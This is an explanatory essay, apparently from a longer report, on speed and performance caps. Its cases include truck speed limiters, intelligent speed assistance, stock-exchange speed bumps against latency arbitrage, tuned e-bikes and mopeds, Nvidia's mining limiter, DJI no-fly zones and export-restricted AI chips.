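European law began requiring speed limiters on heavy trucks and buses in the mid-1990s and later extended the rule to trucks as light as 3.5 tonnes. The limiters hold trucks to 90 km/h (56 mph) and buses to 100 km/h. Australia, Japan, Ontario and Quebec also require limiters on large trucks.

The European Commission ordered Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013). The researchers first looked for changes in recorded speeds and crashes and found no clear effect, mainly because the data were poor. The crash rate for trucks had fallen steadily since 1995, and no change in the trend could clearly be attributed to limiters. In Britain, almost all trucks were already driving below the limiter speed before the rule applied to lighter trucks.

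They then modelled what would happen without limiters, assuming that truck speeds would spread out evenly on both sides of an average. The model gave these results:

- **Speed.** On motorways where trucks may legally drive at 90 km/h, limiters lowered their average speed from 90 to 87 km/h. Where the legal limit was 80 km/h, the average fell from 85 to 84 km/h.
- **Safety.** Fatal motorway crashes involving trucks or buses fell by 9%, which saved about 50 lives a year.
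- **Fuel.** Carbon dioxide emissions from these vehicles, which depend closely on fuel use, fell by about 1%.
- **Journey time.** The modelled speeds imply that a 500 km motorway trip takes about 11 minutes longer in the first group of countries and 4 minutes longer in the second, or 3.4% and 1.2%.

The safety results, which the researchers called indicative, depend on the assumed speeds. If trucks without limiters would now drive much faster than 90 km/h, both the lives saved and the time lost would be greater.

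Although the European cap is set at a lower speed, it seems to restrict trucks less than the American one would have, mainly because European speed limits for trucks are lower. In Belgium, trucks may drive at 90 km/h on motorways, so the limiter blocks only speeds that are already illegal. In Ireland the legal limit is 80 km/h, so the limiter prevents only the worst speeding. A 65 mph limiter in Texas would have taken away 20 mph of legal speed.

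The European rule also covers all competing heavy trucks. Transport & Mobility Leuven considered this equal treatment the main argument for setting the rule at European level. In its survey, 82% of government respondents wanted to keep the existing limits for heavy trucks, as did 59% of other respondents, such as industry and safety organisations. Some countries noticed a shift towards vans, which need no limiter, but other regulations could also explain it.

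### Tampering and making up time

A driver or company can regain speed by changing the limiter's settings, as some owners do with electric bicycles and mopeds. The 2016 proposal would not have required manufacturers to prevent this. The truck makers' association estimated that developing tamper-proof units would cost the industry $150 million to $200 million, and NHTSA and FMCSA doubted that they could write a test covering methods of tampering nobody had yet invented. With a fully locked unit, an owner who simply fitted tyres of a different size might also have to replace the whole engine computer, at a cost of $2,000 or more.

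The agencies relied on detecting tampering instead. The unit would have stored the last two changes to its settings, with the date and time, for inspectors to read. Police could also have treated any truck driving faster than the set speed as evidence of a faulty or altered limiter. The maximum fine would have been $2,750 for drivers and $11,000 for companies. Someone who altered a limiter might have erased the record of it by then making two harmless changes.

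It is unclear how common tampering is. Hanowski and colleagues report that electronic units have made it less of a problem than it used to be. People interviewed for the European evaluation did not see fraud as a problem, although the researchers found reports of it from outside the EU. Officials and trade groups may know only about the cases that inspectors catch.

Drivers can also comply with the cap but speed on roads where the limit is lower. Bishop, Murray and colleagues (2008), in *Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations*, surveyed users of limiters, and 88% thought it likely that drivers went faster in lower-speed zones to make up time. Almost 96% still said that limiters did not harm safety or productivity. The survey collected opinions and did not measure speeds, and many respondents blamed drivers' habits more than the device.

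Slower roads offer little chance to recover the time. To make up 5 of the 33 minutes lost on a 500-mile trip, a driver would have to average almost 49 mph over 50 miles of 45 mph road. Making up all 33 minutes over that distance would take an average of 89 mph. But even a little speeding may do more harm in a town, where people are on foot, than on a motorway.

A limiter that followed each road's speed limit would prevent this without taking away any legal speed. In 2016, NHTSA and FMCSA considered such limiters, which would use satellite positioning or cameras, but doubted that they were practical or worth the cost at the time.

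### Speed assistance in cars

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a milder version of that idea, called intelligent speed assistance. The system identifies the local speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both, and warns the driver or gently resists if the car exceeds it. The driver can override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the next journey.

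Many drivers do switch off speed assistance. It was the most frequently disabled safety feature in a survey by the British consumer group Which?, according to CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*. Automatic emergency braking came third, at 34%, so at least that share of the British drivers surveyed had turned off speed assistance. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* explains that the figures include anyone who turned a feature off at least some of the time, so the share who never use it is smaller.

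Truck drivers behave similarly. In a survey of more than 500 truck drivers, described in ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), 59% did not keep their assistance systems on all the time and almost a fifth often switched them off. Lane keeping was the most frequently disabled system, at 56%, followed by speed assistance.

Some drivers have good reason to be annoyed. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found that some systems often misread the speed limit. A false warning does little harm by itself, but it can lead the driver to turn the system off and lose the correct warnings too.

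The loss of protection also depends on who switches the system off. If a third of drivers disable it and they do half of all speeding, it can prevent at most the other half. Commercial drivers have an extra reason to ignore warnings, and the European Cyclists' Federation told Transport & Mobility Leuven that a warning is easy to disregard when a delivery is due. The Leuven researchers' modelling predicted greater safety benefits from systems that respond actively than from those that only inform. Yet none of the government respondents who chose a type of speed assistance for commercial vehicles preferred one that drivers could not override.

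Better design could keep more drivers from switching the system off. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* suggests starting with a visual warning and adding sound or vibration only if the driver doesn't slow down. It also suggests allowing a small margin over the speed limit before the sound starts, since drivers who used audible alerts tended to choose a higher threshold. Setting the margin as a percentage of the limit would keep it small on residential streets. A 10% margin would allow 77 mph on a 70 mph road but only 22 mph on a 20 mph street.

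## Deliberate delays in financial trading

Trading a few millionths of a second sooner may benefit a firm only if it beats a rival, whereas a faster truck is useful even if every other truck is just as fast. Some stock exchanges have therefore introduced speed bumps, which are short delays on some or all orders. If speed at this scale is valuable only for beating rivals, slowing everyone down should cost investors almost nothing.

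### How a fast trader picks off an outdated price

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Firms called market makers post both kinds of offer and earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. For example, a market maker in London might offer to buy a share at £10.00 and sell it at £10.02, a spread of 2p.

1. The price of share-index futures jumps in Chicago, and every trading firm can see that the London share is now worth about £10.05.
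2. The market maker sends a message cancelling the offer to sell at £10.02.
3. At the same moment, other firms send orders to buy at £10.02.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If a buy order comes first, its sender pays £10.02 for a share worth £10.05, and the market maker loses 3p.

Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping. Against five equally fast snipers, the market maker reacts first only one time in six, so each jump costs it 2.5p per share on average. It recovers this loss by widening its spread. If it sells ten shares to ordinary investors for every share it has on offer when the price jumps, it must charge those investors an extra 0.25p per share.

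*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) builds on a 2015 theory by Budish, Cramton and Shim that explains why sniping leads to a race for speed. The winner takes the whole prize however small its lead, so every firm has a reason to become slightly faster than the others. Once they have all bought the same equipment, each has the same chance of winning as before, and the money has been spent. More speed never ends the race, because an exchange that handles messages one at a time always has to put one firm first. Firms have built microwave links between financial centres, moved trading programs from software onto chips and rented space next to the exchanges' computers. The race is also part of the reason the trading firms in Branwen's example could not wait for a human overseer.

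Some of this speed is useful. *Asymmetric speed bumps* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2019) points out that a market maker who can cancel quickly loses less to snipers and can offer a narrower spread, and most studies link faster trading with narrower spreads. But speed also lets firms profit from other people's research. When an investor who has studied a company starts buying its shares on one exchange, fast traders notice and buy on the other exchanges before the investor's orders arrive there. Research then pays less, so investors do less of it and prices become less accurate. A good cap would therefore stop snipers without slowing market makers.

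### What the race costs investors

Ordinary exchange data record only successful trades and cancellations, so they omit the failed attempts of traders who lost a race. Britain's financial regulator, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, obtained every message from the London Stock Exchange, including those for failed attempts, for 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to act on the same price almost simultaneously, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), and some succeeded while others failed.

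Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day per company, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

To estimate what investors would save without sniping, the researchers compared the price in each race with the market price ten seconds later, which gave the winner's profit. They then divided the total profit by the value of all trading outside races. The result was 0.53 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. Those other trades cost investors about 3.2 basis points each, so

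saving = 0.53 / 3.2 ≈ 17%

The calculation assumes that if market makers stopped losing money to snipers, they would pass on the whole saving through narrower spreads. The investor would then save about 53p out of £3.20 on a £10,000 trade.

The worldwide estimate divides by all trading, including races, which lowers the figure to 0.42 basis points. Applied to global share trading in 2018, that rate gives about $4.8 billion a year. Both estimates depend heavily on what counts as a race. With a window of 50 microseconds, the saving falls to 7% and the worldwide total to $2.3 billion, while with three milliseconds (thousandths of a second) they rise to 42% and $8.4 billion. The worldwide total also depends on other stock markets resembling London's, and it leaves out futures, currencies and options.

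The winners of races take the $5 billion from market makers, so a cap that ended sniping would mostly move this money rather than destroy it. The fast firms would lose it and, if competition worked well, investors would get it. Society as a whole would gain whatever the firms now spend trying to win races.

### Delays on everyone, delays on some, and batch auctions

Whether a delay stops sniping depends on which messages it holds back. Suppose a sniper's order reaches the exchange 100 microseconds after the news and the market maker's cancellation arrives 5 microseconds later.

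| Rule | Exchange handles the buy order | Exchange handles the cancellation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | after 100 microseconds | after 105 | sniper gets the old price |
| 350-microsecond delay on everything | after 450 | after 455 | sniper gets the old price |
| 350-microsecond delay only on orders that would trade at once | after 450 | after 105 | market maker escapes |
| Auction every 1,000 microseconds | after 1,000 | before the auction | market maker escapes |

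A symmetric delay slows every message equally, so it doesn't change the order in which they arrive. An asymmetric delay gives market makers a head start, but it still fails if they are too slow. For example, a cancellation that arrived 400 microseconds after the sniper's order would come too late.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed the auction in the last row as a remedy. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then carries them out together at a single price. Even if a market maker fails to cancel in time, the snipers have to compete on price instead of speed, which pushes the price towards £10.05. The interval can be too short for any investor to notice. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2020) estimate that half a millisecond to one millisecond would probably be enough.

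The American exchange IEX delays incoming messages by 350 microseconds, but it adjusts the prices of pegged orders, which automatically follow the market, without delay. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, explain that this makes the delay asymmetric, although many people describe it as symmetric. By the time a sniper's order gets through, IEX has already updated the pegged order's price. An ordinary offer at a fixed price has no such protection, because the market maker's cancellation is delayed as long as the sniper's order.

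Aldrich and Friedman's *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (2018) describes a model in which this kind of delay can make trading cheaper but typically makes queuing for a trade more costly.

### IEX in the United States

IEX began delaying orders in 2013 as a private trading venue. When it became a full stock exchange in 2016, it moved shares to the new system in alphabetical order. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) used this as a natural experiment. A company's place in the alphabet has nothing to do with how its shares trade, so the shares that had not yet moved could serve as a control group.

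Trading costs fell on average, with the largest drop for shares that already traded heavily on IEX. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) reports the effect Hu found as 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or about 3% of the spread. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders. The effect on price accuracy was mixed.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the delay. When IEX became an exchange, American rules began to protect its displayed prices, so other traders could no longer ignore a better price there. The gains may have come from this new status rather than from the 350-microsecond delay. Those rules required an exchange to fill orders immediately, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American exchanges, had to reinterpret them to allow the delay. It decided that "immediate" could include a delay too short to interfere with fair access,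 according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*.

Hu, who worked at the SEC, also studied 28 shares for which IEX stopped displaying prices. Markets Media's *SEC’s Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) reports that market quality did not change. If the delayed prices had caused the market's improvement, hiding them should have made market quality at least slightly worse, although 28 shares are a small sample.

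### TSX Alpha in Canada

On 21 September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Traders could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee and posting offers, usually for at least 500 or 700 shares, that waited in the order book. They could also cancel those offers without delay.

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that market makers used this head start against large investors. Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares, and Alpha and two other exchanges each show 1,000 for sale. The investor's software sends an order to all three. The orders on the other two exchanges go through at once, and market makers on Alpha see those trades and withdraw their offers while the investor's third order is still waiting. Market makers withdrew about two thirds of the shares on offer at Alpha in this way, up from 15%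 before the change. In the example, the investor would get only about 330 shares there and have to look for the rest at a worse price. Because the length of the delay is random, it is hard for the investor to avoid this by sending Alpha's order slightly early.

Alpha's market makers lost 0.6 cents less per share to informed traders, and their earnings per share rose by more than a cent. On other exchanges, those losses grew by 0.3 cents because more of the large orders ended up there. Across the market, spreads widened by about 0.2 cents. They widened only for shares in which a single large order often uses up everything on offer at the best price, and the increase for those shares was 0.3 to 0.45 cents.

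Alpha also changed its fees on the day it introduced the delay, and began paying traders for accepting offers rather than for posting them. To separate the two changes, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX2, an exchange that had the same kind of fees but no delay. Fast market makers earned more on Alpha than on CX2 and slower ones earned less, which suggests that the delay, rather than the fees, caused the difference.

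Other researchers disagree about the overall effect. In a 2022 study described by Aramian and Comerton-Forde, Anderson and colleagues found that Alpha's redesign had a neutral or slightly positive effect on the whole market. They attributed the improvement to small investors, who traded more on Alpha after the change. Small orders rarely need more than one exchange, so the disappearing offers would hardly affect them.

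### Eurex in Germany

In June 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying orders in French and German share options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price). The delay applies only to orders that would trade immediately, and lasts three milliseconds for the French options. Many of these options also trade on Euronext in Paris, which had no delay, and each exchange handled about half the trading.

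Le Moign compared trading on the two exchanges in the five months before the change and the seven months after it. In the simplest comparison, the spread that market makers on Eurex advertised fell by 15.9%. However, the spread that traders actually paid fell by only 0.6%, and volume fell by 5.1%. A more detailed analysis separated options by where they traded:

| Options | Advertised spread | Quantity on offer |
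|---|---|---|
| On Eurex, also available on Euronext | down 8.5% | up 17.3% |
| On Euronext, also available on Eurex | down 7.2% | up 23.7% |
| Available only on Eurex | no significant change | no significant change |

An indirect measure of fast trading fell on Eurex and rose on Euronext, so some fast traders probably moved to Euronext. Le Moign suggests that they competed with the firms already there and so narrowed spreads on Euronext too. But something else that affected both exchanges could have produced the same pattern. If the delay worked by stopping snipers, it should also have helped the options that traded only on Eurex. Aramian and Comerton-Forde review an analysis by the French market regulator that found narrower advertised spreads for those options, but no fall in what traders paid.

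Eurex was satisfied enough to extend the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022. The experiment is weak evidence of a large benefit but better evidence that the delay did little harm, because Eurex kept its market share and trading did not become more expensive on either exchange.

### Why the studies disagree

Alpha and Eurex both exempted market makers and chose delays of similar length, but trading became more expensive only in Canada. The most likely reason is that market makers on Eurex could use the extra time mainly to react to news, such as a change in the price of the underlying share, while those on Alpha could also react to the first half of an investor's order. This is possible only where investors routinely split orders between exchanges, as they do with Canadian shares. Share options trade far less often, with each of the two European exchanges handling roughly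 1,400 to 1,600 trades a day across tens of thousands of different options.

Traders can also leave an exchange that delays orders. Brolley and Cimon modelled this in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery* with two exchanges, only one of which has a delay. Investors trading on information need to trade quickly, so they move to the undelayed exchange. Market makers on the delayed exchange then face fewer informed traders and can narrow their spreads, while those on the other exchange face more and widen theirs. According to Le Moign's summary, investors as a group are worse off, because waiting harms some of them.

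This would explain why an exchange can report good results from a delay that does not benefit the market as a whole. Alpha fits the model well, since its market makers gained while those elsewhere lost, but Eurex does not, because the undelayed exchange improved too. Any study that looks only at the exchange with the delay will tend to overstate the benefit. Aramian and Comerton-Forde consider the evidence on whole markets inconclusive, partly because the exchanges that introduced delays were small and often changed other rules at the same time.

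### Whether a delay ends the race

Even a delay that protects market makers leaves the snipers racing one another. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), Khapko and Zoican tested how much snipers would still spend on speed. They had 56 management students in Toronto trade in groups of three, with a computer as the market maker. Students started each of 32 rounds with 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on faster orders. The computer's price then became outdated, and the student whose order arrived first won 100 coins, unless the computer had already cancelled the price.

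Arrival times were random, but spending more made an early arrival likelier. If a student's orders arrive at an average rate of *r* per second, the two rivals' rates add up to *R*, and the computer cancels at a rate of *m*, then

chance of winning = *r* / (*r* + *R* + *m*)

Delaying everyone, including the computer, leaves this chance unchanged. Delaying only the students by *D* seconds multiplies it by e^(−*mD*), the probability that the computer has not yet cancelled when the delay ends.

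With the most expensive technology in the experiment, a student who spent everything cut the average arrival time from 5 seconds to 2, which raised *r* from 0.2 to 0.5. The computer took 5 seconds on average, so *m* was 0.2. Each student's chance of winning would then be:

| Who buys speed | No delay, or a delay on everyone | 2-second delay on students only |
|---|---|---|
| All three students | 29% | 20% |
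| Only the two rivals | 14% | 10% |
| Nobody | 25% | 17% |

Without a delay, a student whose two rivals have bought speed can gain about 15 percentage points, worth 15 coins, by buying it too for 10 coins. But if nobody bought it, each of the three would expect 35 coins (25 from the race and 10 unspent) instead of 29. The 2-second delay lowers the benefit of buying speed from 15 coins to about 10, which barely covers the price.

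The students behaved roughly as the model predicted. Without a delay, they spent 75% of their coins on speed. Delays on the students alone reduced spending by 20%, and lengthening such a delay by two seconds reduced spending by about another 8%. Delays on everyone had no effect. The model also predicted that random delays would encourage spending, because a fast trader might get lucky, but the experiment showed no difference between random and fixed delays.

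Students playing for small sums may not behave like trading firms. A real firm also uses the same equipment on many exchanges, so a delay on one would probably reduce its spending by less than 20%.

### Why most exchanges stay fast

Few exchanges have adopted delays, even though delays can protect investors. Budish and colleagues argue that this is because exchanges profit from the race for speed. American stock exchanges earned about $1 billion in 2018 by selling fast data feeds and space next to their computers, about five times what they earned from fees on regular trading.

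In their model, the first exchange to eliminate sniping would attract all the trading from its uncapped competitors, because it would offer better prices and investors can easily switch between American exchanges. It could then charge a fee slightly below what sniping used to cost. But other exchanges would copy it, competition would drive the fee to zero, and no exchange would earn anything from selling speed. So although each exchange has a reason to go first, they all prefer that none does. An exchange that expects rivals to copy it quickly won't make the change.

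When Budish and colleagues wrote, the Chicago Stock Exchange was the only American stock exchange to have proposed a design that would end sniping of publicly displayed prices. It had only 0.5% of the market, so it had little income from speed to lose. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange bought it, and the Chicago exchange withdrew the proposal.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde give a simpler reason. Fast firms do a large share of all trading, and an exchange that slows them down may lose their business and the fees they pay. How a regulator should respond depends on which explanation is right. If exchanges are protecting their income from speed, a regulator might change the whole market by helping one of them adopt a delay. If they are right to fear losing customers, only a rule for every exchange would work.

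### Exchanges with delays in 2025 and 2026

IEX provides a partial test because it has kept its delay for a decade. Bryan Harkins of IEX told Markets Media that the exchange handled a record 3.6% of American share trading in December 2025, or 6% of trading on exchanges. IEX's *Closing Time* (2026) puts the share at around 4% by April 2026. Its *More of the Day Belongs to ETFs* (2026) puts IEX's share of on-exchange trading in exchange-traded funds at nearly 10%. The growth has not been steady, and *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), from the competing exchange group Cboe, reports a noticeable decline in June.

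IEX's 4% share shows that a delay doesn't have to drive customers away, but in the model of Budish and colleagues, the first exchange without sniping would win the whole market. IEX doesn't fully fit that description, because its delay protects only pegged orders. Its customers may also come for other reasons, since it is popular for large hidden trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices.

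IEX also plans to use its speed bump on a new options exchange, where market makers must update thousands of prices whenever a share price moves. Markets Media reported that IEX had hoped to open the exchange by the first quarter of 2026, but a notice the SEC published in 2026 still described the launch as coming "later this year".

Batch auctions have had less success. Some European exchanges hold similar periodic auctions, though their design differs from the one Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed. Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that these auctions have attracted only a small share of trading.

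The European exchange Aquis imposed the strictest cap. From February 2016 it barred firms that trade with their own money from accepting other people's offers, which amounted to an infinite delay on their orders. A 2023 study by Qu, which Aramian and Comerton-Forde summarise, found that the ban narrowed spreads on Aquis by 11% and doubled the quantity on offer at the best European price, without harming other exchanges. But Aquis lifted the ban in 2023, saying that trading had eventually declined and that orders were taking longer to fill because the firms that would have accepted them were not allowed to. A delay of a few milliseconds stops a fast firm from accepting an outdated offer but still lets it accept a fairly priced one. The ban also blocked the fairly priced trades, which customers wanted back.

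## Limits that buyers remove from their own devices

Aquis could lift its own ban when customers objected. People who own a capped device can't change the rule, but they can often remove the cap in private, as some truck owners do with speed limiters. So the effect of such a cap depends on how many owners leave it in place.

### Electric bicycles and mopeds

In the European Union, the motor of an ordinary electric bicycle must cut out at 25 km/h, although the rider can still pedal faster. Under Dutch law, a bicycle whose motor provides power beyond that speed counts as a moped, so its rider must be at least 16 and wear a helmet.

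*Opgevoerde elektrische fietsen* (Jansen and Winninghoff, 2023), a study for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, drew on six interviews and three group discussions with owners who had altered their electric bicycles to go faster or planned to. Many disliked feeling the motor cut out just as they got going, and some thought the limit was arbitrary because they could ride faster on an ordinary bicycle. Most wanted to ride at only 25 to 30 km/h, and one woman whose bicycle could reach 50 km/h had set it to 28.

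The owners also wanted to arrive sooner, though on their usual trips of 5 to 25 km they often gained only a few minutes. A 10 km ride takes 24 minutes at a steady 25 km/h and 20 minutes at 30 km/h. Over 400 commuting trips a year, those four minutes add up to about 27 hours. Owners typically mentioned prices of €150 to €250 for the alteration, and some who had not yet paid doubted that saving five minutes was worth the money. For one make of bicycle, an app made the alteration for €10.

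Delivery riders gain more from removing the limit. Suppose a delivery takes 12 minutes of riding at 25 km/h and 8 minutes at the restaurant and the customer's door. At 35 km/h the riding takes under 9 minutes, so the rider can make about a fifth more deliveries an hour. One participant had worked out how soon the extra deliveries would pay for the alteration. In Britain, the motor must cut out at 15.5 mph. According to Auto Express, 27 police forces there seized 937 electric bicycles in the year to August 2024, up from 511 the year before, and the "vast majority" were used for deliveries.

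The number of seizures depends on how hard the police look, and the share of bicycles that owners have altered is unknown. MTI, a transport research institute in California, says nobody knows how many illegal electric bicycles are on that state's roads, but the percentage may be quite high. Many were already too powerful when sold, so their owners had no cap to remove. In Cyprus, by contrast, a company told the Cyprus Mail (*Tampered electric bicycles clock triple the legal speed police warn*, 2026) that bicycles leave the shop limited to 25 km/h and that users easily unlock them to reach up to three times that speed.

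Older measurements of mopeds come closer to a count of how many owners remove a limit. Dutch light mopeds are limited to 25 km/h, but SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, reports that about 74% of riders measured in Amsterdam between 2012 and 2014 exceeded that speed. Their average was 31 km/h. These riders had not necessarily altered their mopeds, because the Dutch cyclists' union found that rented light mopeds could often reach 35 to 40 km/h. SWOV adds that actual speeds were often close to 35 km/h, the test-bench speed at which the authorities would prosecute, so many riders may have been keeping to the enforced limit rather than the legal one.

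In *Factors contributing to young moped rider accidents in Denmark*, Møller and Haustein (2016) studied 128 accidents involving riders aged 16 or 17 and judged that a tuned moped had contributed to 29% of them. The share of all mopeds that are tuned may differ, because faster mopeds may crash more often.

Roadside checks miss many altered bicycles. New Atlas reports that Dutch police have 247 roller test stations, on which an officer pedals the bicycle until the motor cuts out, and that owners pay a €290 fine if the motor keeps helping beyond the limit. But the test measures only the current setting. *Vragen van het lid Veltman (VVD)* (Veltman, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions, cites police reports that officers could not fine the great majority of riders of altered fatbikes (electric bicycles with wide tyres), because the riders switched back to a legal setting when stopped.

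The Dutch government is trying to tighten the cap. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, announced plans for a separate fatbike category with a minimum age, possible approval tests for motors and control systems, and research into businesses that offer tuning. An injury register recorded no fatbike casualties in 2020 and 301 in 2024, but fatbikes also became much more common, and the figures do not separate altered fatbikes from unaltered ones. Researchers had earlier warned that sellers would adapt to a separate category, and the minister conceded that lighter models or those with thinner tyres might fall outside it.

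### Graphics cards that slowed down for miners

In February 2021 Nvidia tried to stop cryptocurrency miners from buying up a graphics card intended for computer games. Miners earned coins by running huge numbers of calculations on their cards. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, then the main currency mined on such cards, and cut their speed by about 50%. Games would run at full speed, so the cap took nothing from the customers Nvidia wanted to serve. The company also launched a separate line of cards for miners.

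AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* pointed out that halving a card's mining speed also halved the miner's income. Profit could fall by more than half. If electricity cost 20% of a card's uncapped income and the cap did not reduce its power use, profit would fall from 80% of that income to 30%, a drop of more than 60%.

Much of this loss came from having to compete with miners whose cards weren't capped. Ethereum divided a roughly fixed number of new coins among miners by computing power, so if every card had slowed by half, each miner would have received about as many coins as before. But the cap covered only the new card. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* noted that owners of earlier cards could keep their old drivers, and predicted that programmers would find a way around the limit because it would be profitable.

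The limit first failed within weeks of the launch, when Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without it. Nvidia then strengthened the limit and extended it to other new cards, but mining programs recovered part of the lost speed in 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so Nvidia dropped the limit from its drivers soon afterwards. The limit had slowed many miners for about a year, which may have been long enough to matter during a shortage of cards.

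### Drones that refused to fly

In 2013, DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, began limiting where its drones could fly. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas, such as airports and prisons. If it was in or near one, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not enter (Fortune, 2015). When Fortune described the system, DJI was about to deliver a new version through a compulsory update.

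The limit didn't affect most pilots, because they had no wish to fly near an airport, but it caused considerable trouble for those who had permission to do so. American pilots could get automatic approval from the aviation authority within moments, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI says this caused missed jobs and was unacceptable for emergency services. Its map also differed from the official one in places, so the limit could block legal flights.

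In January 2025 DJI replaced the block with a warning in the United States, a year after similar changes in parts of Europe. Pilots now see the official restricted areas on the screen and decide for themselves whether to fly there. DJI (2025) argues that the block made sense when drones were new and rules were sparse, but that regulators now have their own maps and can identify drones in flight. Regulators had also never required drones to block flights. The company describes the old system as educational, but it also prevented drones from taking off.

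It is hard to tell whether safety suffered. DJI reports "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe but gives no figures, and it has an interest in the answer. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) mentions an unauthorised DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. The collision happened on 9 January, four days before the American change, so the new warnings did not cause it.

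Some owners had bypassed the block before 2025, though no reliable count exists. DJI removed it for everyone else with an update, which is also how it had imposed it. A maker that keeps control of a device after selling it can maintain a cap its customers don't want, but it can also give in to them. DJI had to handle the applications and complaints, while most of the block's benefit went to people in aircraft and on the ground.

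### AI chips with slower connections

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. The limit on connections was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's H100 exceeded it, so the company made a version for China, the H800, with the connection slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 was just as fast as the H100 at the calculations used to train language models. It was slower at very precise scientific calculations, but AI developers rarely need those.

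Connections between chips matter because no single chip can hold a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model V3 on 2,048 H800s, arranged in machines of eight. V3 includes 256 "experts", small networks spread over many chips, and it sends each token (a word or part of a word) to eight of these experts. The chips therefore exchange data constantly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that communication between machines takes about as long as calculation.

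DeepSeek's engineers could not speed up the connections, so they changed the training instead:

- They split the work so that a chip could calculate with one batch of data while another batch was travelling.
- They let each token visit experts in at most four machines. One copy goes to each machine over the slower network, and the connections inside the machine pass it on. If the eight experts were in eight different machines, the network would have to carry twice as many copies.
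- They avoided a common method of dividing each calculation among several chips, because it relies heavily on the connection that Nvidia had slowed.
- They sent some of the data in a less precise format, which halved its volume.

Overlapping the two kinds of work changes what a cap costs. If calculation takes one unit of time and communication takes another, doing them in turn takes two units. Doing them simultaneously takes only as long as the slower one:

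time with overlap = max(calculation, communication)

If communication and calculation overlap and each takes one unit of time, the whole process takes one unit. A slower connection lengthens the process only when communication takes longer than calculation. If communication took two units, for example, the total time would double.

The cap still had drawbacks for DeepSeek. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication instead of calculation. An H800 has 132 such units, so this was about 15% of them, although an uncapped chip would also have needed some for communication. DeepSeek's engineers also had to spend time on the redesign. They did not train the same model on H100s for comparison, so the full loss is unknown, but they describe V3's performance as state of the art. Cutting the connection speed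 by 56% did not destroy most of the chip's value to them.

Part of the reason is that the cap slowed the connection inside each machine, which was still about four times as fast as the network between machines, the tighter bottleneck. A limit on the number of chips was harder to work around. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could link up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over 2,000.

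### From slowed chips to licensed ones

The United States also barred the H800 in October 2023, when it replaced its limit on connection speed with one on computing power. It has since moved towards licensing powerful chips case by case. In January 2026 it made the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, eligible for such licences. It later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, with a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 covered more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

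In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong without import approval. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

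Chinese buyers had meanwhile found other suppliers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models on hardware from the Chinese company Huawei, though running a finished model is easier than training one. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that Chinese-made chips had already taken the market. The restrictions may therefore have destroyed value for Nvidia that relaxing them did not restore.

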